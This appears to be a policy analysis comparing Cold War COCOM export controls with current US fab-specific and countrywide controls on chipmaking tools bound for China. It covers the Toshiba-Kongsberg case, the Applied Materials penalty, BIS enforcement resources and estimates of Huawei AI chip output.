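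The United States wanted the strictest lists, yet it made about two-fifths of these requests, and COCOM refused none of its requests. American companies led the world in computers, which accounted for 63% of the value of approved exceptions in 1977. The United States also objected in 30 of the 31 cases that COCOM refused that year. Some allies suspected it of using the system to help its own companies. In the 1980s, a panel of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, looked for evidence of this and found none, according to the Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*.

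After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for Soviet buyers. This turned a permissive licensing system into a near-ban without requiring changes to the lists.

### The Kama River truck plant

Sales to a civilian factory could help the Soviet army. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union asked Western companies to help equip a huge truck plant near the Kama River. According to a memo to President Nixon, since released by the CIA, Moscow intended to build the plant with or without American companies. The Soviet Union signed contracts worth nearly $1.3 billion, including about $500 million with American firms, according to the CIA's *Truck Production at the Soviet Kama River Plant* (1985). The CIA thought this help brought the plant into operation at least five years sooner.

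Production of Kama trucks began in 1976. Less than four years later, the US government identified the trucks with Soviet forces in Afghanistan, according to Farnsworth's (1980) *New York Times* report, *Soviet Is Using Trucks U.S. Technology Built in Afghan Operations*. The agreement for US help with the project did not restrict how the Soviet Union used the trucks.

The CIA estimated that the armed forces had received 45,000–65,000 Kama trucks by the end of 1984. That is about 8–12% of the plant's output by then, and the CIA expected the share to reach 20–30% at full capacity.

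The military benefit from the Kama plant came from its trucks, so inspectors could have found every Western machine where it was supposed to be and the military would still have benefited. Similarly, a Chinese fab could use its tools only for mature chips and sell some of those chips to missile makers. A fab-specific rule based on nodes would not prevent this. Kama is a weaker parallel for a fab that secretly moves to 7 nm production, because the truck plant made the product it was built to make.

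In 1980 and 1981 the United States stopped its companies from supplying the plant. The CIA found that this caused only short-term disruption. When the US government barred an American firm from selling an engine assembly line, the Soviet Union bought one from Fiat in Italy. It also got parts for the foundry's American computer from Western Europe. It is unclear whether the original sales needed COCOM exceptions. Still, the failed embargo shows how little one country could achieve when its allies sold similar goods.

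### China's changing treatment

During the Korean War, COCOM's members set up a special committee for trade with China and North Korea. They restricted China more tightly than the Soviet Union until 1957. By 1979 Western governments were discussing whether to treat China more leniently, which West German officials feared could break up COCOM.

In 1985 COCOM's members accepted an American proposal to raise the technical level at which sales to China needed the committee's review, so governments could approve more capable goods themselves. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) calls this threshold the "China Green Line". American requests for exceptions had once mainly concerned the Soviet Union, but they increasingly concerned China.

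China was still a communist state, but Washington now saw it as a counterweight to Moscow. Countrywide controls can thus loosen or tighten as relations change, even if the goods remain just as useful to an army.

### How the Soviet Union got chipmaking tools

The Soviet Union had two programmes for acquiring Western technology, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). One obtained documents and single items that Soviet engineers could study or copy. The other bought production equipment in quantity, legally or illegally.

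The second programme supplied more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and early 1980s. In one year the Soviet Union illegally obtained 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces and ten mask aligners, an early type of lithography machine. Western traders falsified licences, named false buyers and set up dummy companies. More than 300 firms in over 30 countries took part, though the manufacturers rarely did so knowingly.

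Some of the 2,500 machines did not need a licence, and COCOM added more chipmaking equipment to its list in the 1980s. But illegal trade was clearly important. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) attributes the "overwhelming share" of militarily significant acquisitions to covert collection and illegal trade.

COCOM was especially weak at preventing other countries from passing on its members' goods. By 1990 the Soviet Union made most of its successful acquisitions through such diversions or through legal purchases in countries outside COCOM, according to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology*. Even under a countrywide rule, officials have to find out whether a buyer in a third country will keep the goods.

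### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

Companies inside COCOM countries also broke the rules. In 1983 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, illegally sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. The Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The deal was worth $17 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* describes the buyer as a Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB.

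The National Academies concluded that the Toshiba machines let the Soviet Union mass-produce quieter propellers, which made its submarines substantially harder to track. Toshiba claimed the Soviets already had French equipment for the job. Norwegian police also found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices between 1974 and 1984 (Los Angeles Times, *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*). The Toshiba sale was therefore probably important, but it may not have been the only reason the submarines became quieter.

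American officials raised the Toshiba case with the Japanese government in 1986, but it did not admit a violation until 1987. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a personal account in a CIA journal, describes the dispute that followed in Washington. The administration opposed trade sanctions and preferred to work with allies on better controls, but Congress passed sanctions in August 1988. The law also barred companies convicted of such sales from exporting to the United States for two to five years.

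Japan and Norway strengthened their export controls after Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg broke rules that both countries had already agreed to. Washington was asking them to enforce a shared policy, whereas the Netherlands now rejects the ban that Washington wants.

The same account reports strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba had transferred chip technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Congressional sources said these deals included a complete chip factory for Czechoslovakia and an assembly line for East Germany, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges*. Japan's government denied that the company had done anything wrong.

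### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimates how many years separated the first deliveries of equivalent American and Soviet products. The table lists some of these estimates alongside findings from the 1985 defence report and the National Academies' later assessment.

| Technology | Estimated lead over the Soviet Union | Source |
|---|---|---|
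| Microprocessors | 4–6 years | CIA |
| Computer memory chips | 3–5 years | CIA |
| Magnetic disk storage | About 10 years | CIA |
| Microelectronics | 4–6 years, down from 10–12 in the mid-1970s | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Most key technologies, about 1990 | At least 5–10 years | National Academies |

The Office of the Secretary of Defense credits imported equipment with much of the Soviet progress in chips, but the National Academies found that acquisitions had not reduced the West's overall lead. The United States led in 15 of 20 militarily important technologies in 1990, up from 13 in 1986. These findings are compatible because the Soviet Union could catch up in chips during the 1970s and still fall behind more generally in the late 1980s.

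The CIA thought the gap would be several years wider if it could account for the volume and quality of production. Companies outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

It blamed much of the lag on central planning, secrecy and production quotas that discouraged quality. Even a complete foreign factory could produce far less than its capacity. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a plant in Yerevan for making an early type of computer memory. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year but produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months. The CIA's account attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals.

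The Soviet Union would therefore probably have stayed behind without an embargo, so the length of its lag does not measure how well COCOM worked. The acquisition programmes are better evidence that the controls mattered, because Moscow spent a lot of money and effort getting around them.

Imports may have held back Soviet innovation too. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* argues that engineers who studied foreign equipment without designing it themselves might be unable to develop it further. This fits ASML's warning that continued sales reduce China's incentive to build its own scanners. But the Soviet example suggests that losing access to foreign machines is not enough to make a country design good ones.

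### What replaced COCOM

COCOM closed on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its former members kept many of its controls in force until the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Wassenaar's members agree on common lists, but each government decides on its own exports and no member can veto another's sale.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is not directed against a particular bloc, and Russia is a member. Changes to its control lists need consensus, so Russia can block a new tool control that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all support. Washington therefore has to negotiate China-specific controls with its allies outside the arrangement.

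### Does the comparison hold?

Allied governments have much more to lose from an embargo on tools for China than they did when COCOM began. China now buys more than a third of the world's chipmaking tools, and Washington offers the Netherlands and Japan nothing comparable to its postwar aid in return for giving up sales.

A ban on chipmaking tools is easier to enforce than COCOM's embargo was, because few companies make the tools. COCOM had to control a long list of industrial goods, many with several suppliers, and neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland could make some of them. A ban on scanners depends mainly on one company, ASML. Scanners are also hard to move secretly, so the diversion that COCOM struggled with is a bigger risk for etchers and spare parts.

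COCOM had a firmer political basis than today's controls. The National Academies reported in 1987 that nobody in the Western alliance seriously disputed the military danger of Soviet access to leading dual-use technology. Members argued about how much to control. Today's allies have no similar agreement that tools for ordinary 28 nm chips are a military threat.

The same study found that many allied officials thought COCOM's list was too long to enforce, and it warned that overly broad controls encouraged lax enforcement. It also criticised American rules on re-exports from allied countries because they offended those countries' sovereignty and signalled mistrust. Both criticisms apply to a broad tool ban that Washington imposes through the FDPR. In 1991, the National Academies found that American companies' concerns about the economic harm from export controls came almost entirely from restrictions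 that allies did not share.

The Soviet record is least useful for predicting how China would respond. Soviet factories struggled to use the equipment they had, and East Germany was trying to buy many of the chipmaking machines it claimed to make, according to the CIA's *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe*. China's chipmakers and toolmakers are far more capable, so China could make much better use of any tools that got through an embargo and would have a better chance of eventually replacing the tools it couldn't get.

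## How do the two approaches compare in enforcement and results?

A countrywide control is easier to enforce than a fab-specific one because an exporter can check before shipping what the tool is and whether it is going to China. It is less clear whether a countrywide ban would have held China's chipmakers back more than the existing rules did, because the two kinds of control have operated together since 2022 and China already has several hundred immersion scanners that a ban on new sales would not remove.

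### Six points of comparison

The end-use rule and company listings, the two forms of fab-specific control, have separate columns because they differ on most points.

| | End-use rule | Company listing | Countrywide control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the exporter must find out | What the fab makes | Who the buyer is, and who owns it if the affiliates rule returns | The tool's specifications and destination |
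| What BIS must prove | That the exporter knew about the advanced production, or could not rule it out | That a listed company took part in the deal | That a controlled tool went to China |
| Where officials can catch a violation | Mostly inside the fab | In sales and shipping records | In the same records, or at a border |
| How a new fab escapes | By hiding what it makes | By staying off the list | It cannot, for the tools covered |
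| Which sales need a licence | Any item for an advanced fab | Usually any item for the company | The controlled tools, for any buyer |
| Lawful trade lost | Least | Sales for the company's mature chips | Sales of those tools to every mature fab |

The burden of proof matters most when a toolmaker has made an honest mistake. Under the end-use rule, a company that checked carefully but was deceived has a good defence. Under a listing it may have none, because the licence requirement depends on who the buyer is. The same is true of a countrywide control on American tools, but for foreign-made tools BIS must still show that the exporter knew they were going to China.

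New fabs can go unlisted for years. BIS listed PXW in December 2022 but took two more years to list its sister companies SwaySure and PST. Each listing also requires a new decision, while a countrywide control covers every future fab with one. Officials can put off listings for diplomatic reasons, and the Congressional Research Service cites reports that BIS held back measures against China during tariff talks in 2025.

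That decision can be weakened too. In 2025 the Trump administration told the American chip designer Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 AI chip in China. In August the administration approved the sales in return for a 15% government share of the proceeds.

Suppliers can also design products to fall just outside a countrywide limit. After BIS restricted two of Nvidia's AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections between chips, and BIS had to write a new rule to cover them. The House Select Committee on the CCP warns that toolmakers could avoid the technical limits on the current countrywide list in the same way. It prefers a limit based on 300 mm wafers, partly because it would be almost impossible to design a tool for advanced fabs that falls outside that limit.

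The number of licence applications depends on how many tools a countrywide control covers. At 2024 sales levels, a ban on immersion scanners would affect about 90 machines a year. A ban on all 300 mm tools could affect more than 2,500 machines from American companies alone, according to the rough estimate given earlier. There would probably be far fewer applications than machines, since one application can cover several machines and few companies would apply if refusal were nearly certain.

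Licences for servicing could be a greater burden. If China has 350 immersion scanners and each needs specialised maintenance every six months, engineers would have to make 700 service visits a year. BIS could cover many visits with one licence, but would then have less control over each one.

A broad ban would also stop much more trade that the US government currently allows. Four of the five toolmakers earned 55% of their 2022–2024 China revenue from customers that Washington had not restricted by February 2025. Some of those customers may deserve restriction, but many make only ordinary chips.

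### The penalty on Applied Materials

Applied Materials' sale of ion implanters to SMIC through South Korea is the best-documented violation of the tool controls. On 11 February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a $252 million penalty, the legal maximum and the second-largest it had ever imposed (*Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2026).

According to an order from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency wrote to Applied on 25 September 2020 that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain goods, including these implanters. The next day a manager told staff to "go into hyper drive" on the plan to finish the machines in Korea. Applied sent the first implanter from Korea in March 2021, three months after BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, and the last in June 2022. SMIC wanted them urgently because a shortage of implanters was delaying the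 expansion of one of its Beijing subsidiaries.

Applied's software blocked shipments to SMIC. Staff overrode the block whenever an order passed a checklist meant to show that work in Korea had turned the implanter into a foreign product. Their analysis relied heavily on the hours of labour done in Korea. BIS rejected this reasoning because production had begun in Massachusetts and nearly all the parts came from there. It accepted that Applied had misunderstood the law, but still penalised the company.

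BIS could rely on Applied's emails, orders and shipping records, without finding out which chips SMIC made with the implanters or sending anyone into a Chinese fab. Under the end-use rule, it would also have had to establish what each fab was making and what Applied knew about it. But even with the simpler case, BIS announced the penalty more than three and a half years after the last shipment, too late to keep the machines from SMIC.

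A countrywide control on implanters would not have settled the main dispute, because Applied thought the finished machines were outside US law. Extending US law to foreign-made tools, as BIS began to do in December 2024, addresses that problem more directly. Companies may still argue about where a tool was made, because the settlement sets no clear standard, according to *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

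The fine was about 1% of Applied's revenue in fiscal 2022 and only about a quarter of the $1 billion a year that Applied thought it would lose if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. A company that expected to escape detection might have thought the risk worth taking. BIS also imposed a three-year ban on Applied's exports but suspended it, provided that the company pays the fine and completes two audits of its trade with China. The ban is a greater threat than the fine. Applied earned about 90% of its revenue abroad, so an active ban could be ruinous. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments have left the company.

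BIS's total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony to Congress by the head of BIS. Besides Applied, Kessler cited settlements with Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, and the German company Bosch. Cadence had sold software to a Chinese military university on the Entity List, and the Bosch case involved a company on the same list. None of the three cases required BIS to prove what a fab made. The cases are a small selection, but they fit the expectation that BIS can prove who received a product more easily than what the buyer did with it.

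### From Chinese fabs to other countries' ports

Under a fully enforced countrywide ban, a Chinese company would gain nothing by lying about which fab had ordered a tool. It would have to get the tool into China illegally or find a supplier the ban did not cover.

Countrywide controls on AI chips have not ended smuggling. Kessler described an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers containing advanced chips through Southeast Asia. Tools are harder to smuggle than chips, and no public evidence confirms that an EUV scanner has reached China. An etcher would be easier to hide than an EUV scanner, and a trader could claim that it was for a fab in another Asian country.

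A buyer could also order a tool in pieces. Applied's implanters routinely arrived at SMIC this way. The main modules came from Massachusetts through Korea, while the outer enclosure and the unit that automates the machine came from Singapore. Workers assembled the tools at SMIC's fab. US controls did not cover the parts from Singapore. A smuggler could similarly spread orders for controlled modules among several traders.

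The US could restrict parts as well as whole machines, but many parts are also spares for tools that Chinese fabs legally own. A customs officer cannot tell whether a vacuum pump will be used to repair an old etcher or build a new one. If officials allowed spare parts for mature fabs, they would again have to check where the parts went inside China.

The third route is to buy from a country with looser rules. In January 2021 an Applied manager warned that several competitors were "knocking on their door" at SMIC and offering immediate delivery. If the US banned sales of American implanters to all of China and US allies did not ban sales of theirs, those competitors could pursue every Chinese customer, including mature fabs that Applied can now supply lawfully. Allied agreement, or US control over allied exports, therefore matters more under a countrywide ban than under a ban on a few companies.

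Enforcement outside China still has a large advantage, because American officials could work with customs services in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, whereas they need Beijing's consent to visit a Chinese fab.

### Does BIS have enough people?

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement staff were "spread too thin" and had more cases than they could handle. He asked for more than twice as many positions:

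| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |

The total budget figures come from Torres (2026), *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate's spending bill would provide $414.2 million, less than BIS requested but 76% more than in 2026. The bill was still a committee draft on 12 November, so BIS cannot count on the money.

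A larger budget would not necessarily improve control of chipmaking tools. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024. But BIS used its largest recent increases mainly for controls on Russia and for a new office that protects technology supply chains. The GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

Fab-specific rules need investigators who can trace Chinese ownership and analysts who can judge what a fab is making, while countrywide rules need engineers to define and classify tools and officers in countries that tools might pass through. Kessler's request includes 38 positions in the licensing unit for engineers and other technical experts, who would be useful under either approach. Forty more officials overseas might achieve more at foreign ports than in China.

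Exporters' own checks also matter, especially under the end-use rule, which relies on companies to judge their customers. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government training for exporters has slowed even as fines have risen. Larger fines may make companies more careful, but they don't help them recognise a false declaration.

### What China can make under the existing rules

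China's most advanced chipmaking has progressed slowly. In November 2025 McGuire said that China still could not make logic chips better than 7 nm at scale, and that its best process had gone from two generations behind the industry leaders in 2019 to three. The most advanced node at which China had ample capacity was five generations behind. In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute reported that SMIC was developing a 5 nm process, with high costs and low yields.

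The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China's capacity to make advanced logic chips had also grown only modestly since BIS listed SMIC in 2020. Chinese companies had a low single-digit share of the world market for these chips in 2025.

Estimates of AI chip production vary widely. Most concern Huawei's Ascend processors, of which the 910C was the most powerful in 2025.

| Source of the figure | Year | Number | What it covers |
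|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 2025 | At most 200,000 | Ascend chips made in China |
| Press reports | 2025 | 250,000 | Production, expressed as 910C chips |
| Analysis cited by the Select Committee | 2025 | 800,000 | 910C chips, helped by stockpiled parts |
| Same analysis | 2026 | About 300,000 | 910C chips, if memory stays scarce |
| Huawei's reported target | 2026 | 1.6 million | Logic dies, before packaging |

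The estimates of 200,000 and 800,000 may both be roughly right, because they seem to count different things. The American Enterprise Institute says that most of the 800,000 chips used logic dies that TSMC had made in Taiwan and Huawei had stockpiled. That would leave fewer than 400,000 with Chinese-made dies, much closer to the US government's figure. The Select Committee attributes the high estimate to stockpiled memory. A finished processor needs both logic dies and memory, so Huawei may have drawn on stockpiles of each.

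The 2026 figures are a target and a forecast, not counts of finished chips. A 910C chip contains two logic dies, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for 800,000 such chips. Huawei could meet its die target and still complete only about 300,000 processors if it could not get enough memory.

Even the highest estimate of Huawei's output is small compared with American production. The Select Committee expected US companies to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. Huawei's output would equal 1.4% of that number on the low estimate and 5.7% on the high one. The gap in computing power would be larger, because Nvidia's leading chips were two to four times as powerful as Huawei's 910C.

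Using the companies' published plans, McGuire calculates that Huawei's best AI chip will have 4% of the power of Nvidia's best by the end of 2027, down from 20% in late 2025. That forecast depends on Nvidia's progress as well as Huawei's, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of export controls.

### Would a countrywide ban have achieved more?

Lithography machines offer the closest comparison between the two approaches. The Netherlands has kept EUV scanners out of all of China, and China has struggled to make chips more advanced than 7 nm. Older immersion scanners were barred only from certain fabs, and China bought large numbers of them. On its face, this favours countrywide controls.

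But the two machines also differ in ways unrelated to how governments controlled them. Fabs use EUV only for advanced chips, so a ban does not affect mature fabs or tempt them to resell the machines. SMIC was also already selling 7 nm chips in 2022, the year BIS introduced its countrywide tool list, so a ban starting then would have come too late to stop it from reaching that node.

The results since 2022 reflect both approaches. Countrywide controls probably explain much of China's difficulty in reaching 5 nm, since McGuire attributes it to a lack of EUV scanners and advanced American etching and deposition tools. The slow growth in 7 nm output is harder to explain. It could reflect the listings of SMIC and other companies, poor yields, or a shortage of memory for AI chips. BIS also placed countrywide controls on that memory in December 2024, so low AI chip output in 2026 might have little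 to do with the rules on tools.

The United States also did not apply fab-specific controls at full strength. BIS approved most of the SMIC licence applications it decided, listed some companies years late, and exempted Dutch and Japanese exports from its rules on foreign-made tools. The Select Committee accepts that listings have some effect on the companies they cover when BIS applies them strictly. A fair test would compare a strict countrywide ban with strict, prompt listings that allies also enforced, but nobody has tried either for node-agnostic tools.

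### The scanners already in China

A new ban would start with China's existing machines in place. The scanner calculations earlier give a rough idea of how many Huawei needs. Suppose that each wafer yields only ten working dies, takes 116 immersion exposures, and passes through scanners running at half speed:

| Huawei's output | Wafers a year | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 dies (200,000 chips) | 40,000 | 4 |
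| 1.6 million dies (2026 target) | 160,000 | 16 |

Huawei's target requires sixteen scanners, less than 5% of China's estimated 350. If a ban had kept out the 90 that China bought in 2024, it would still have about 260, many times the number required. Even a ban in 2022 might not have prevented today's output of AI chips. It could have made larger increases harder, because SMIC also makes phone processors at 7 nm, and most of the other scanners are probably used for mature chips and memory.

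A ban on new sales would force China to choose between using its scanners for AI chips and using them for mature chips, such as those in cars. If a fab making car chips gave up a scanner to AI chip production, it could not order a replacement. The pressure would grow as demand rose and scanners wore out, and it would grow faster if ASML also stopped servicing them. But if the government were willing to make fewer mature chips, China could expand its output of AI chips for years with the scanners it has.

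Those scanners can still be moved from one Chinese fab to another, so BIS would continue to need its fab-specific rules, and a way to check compliance, for as long as the machines work.
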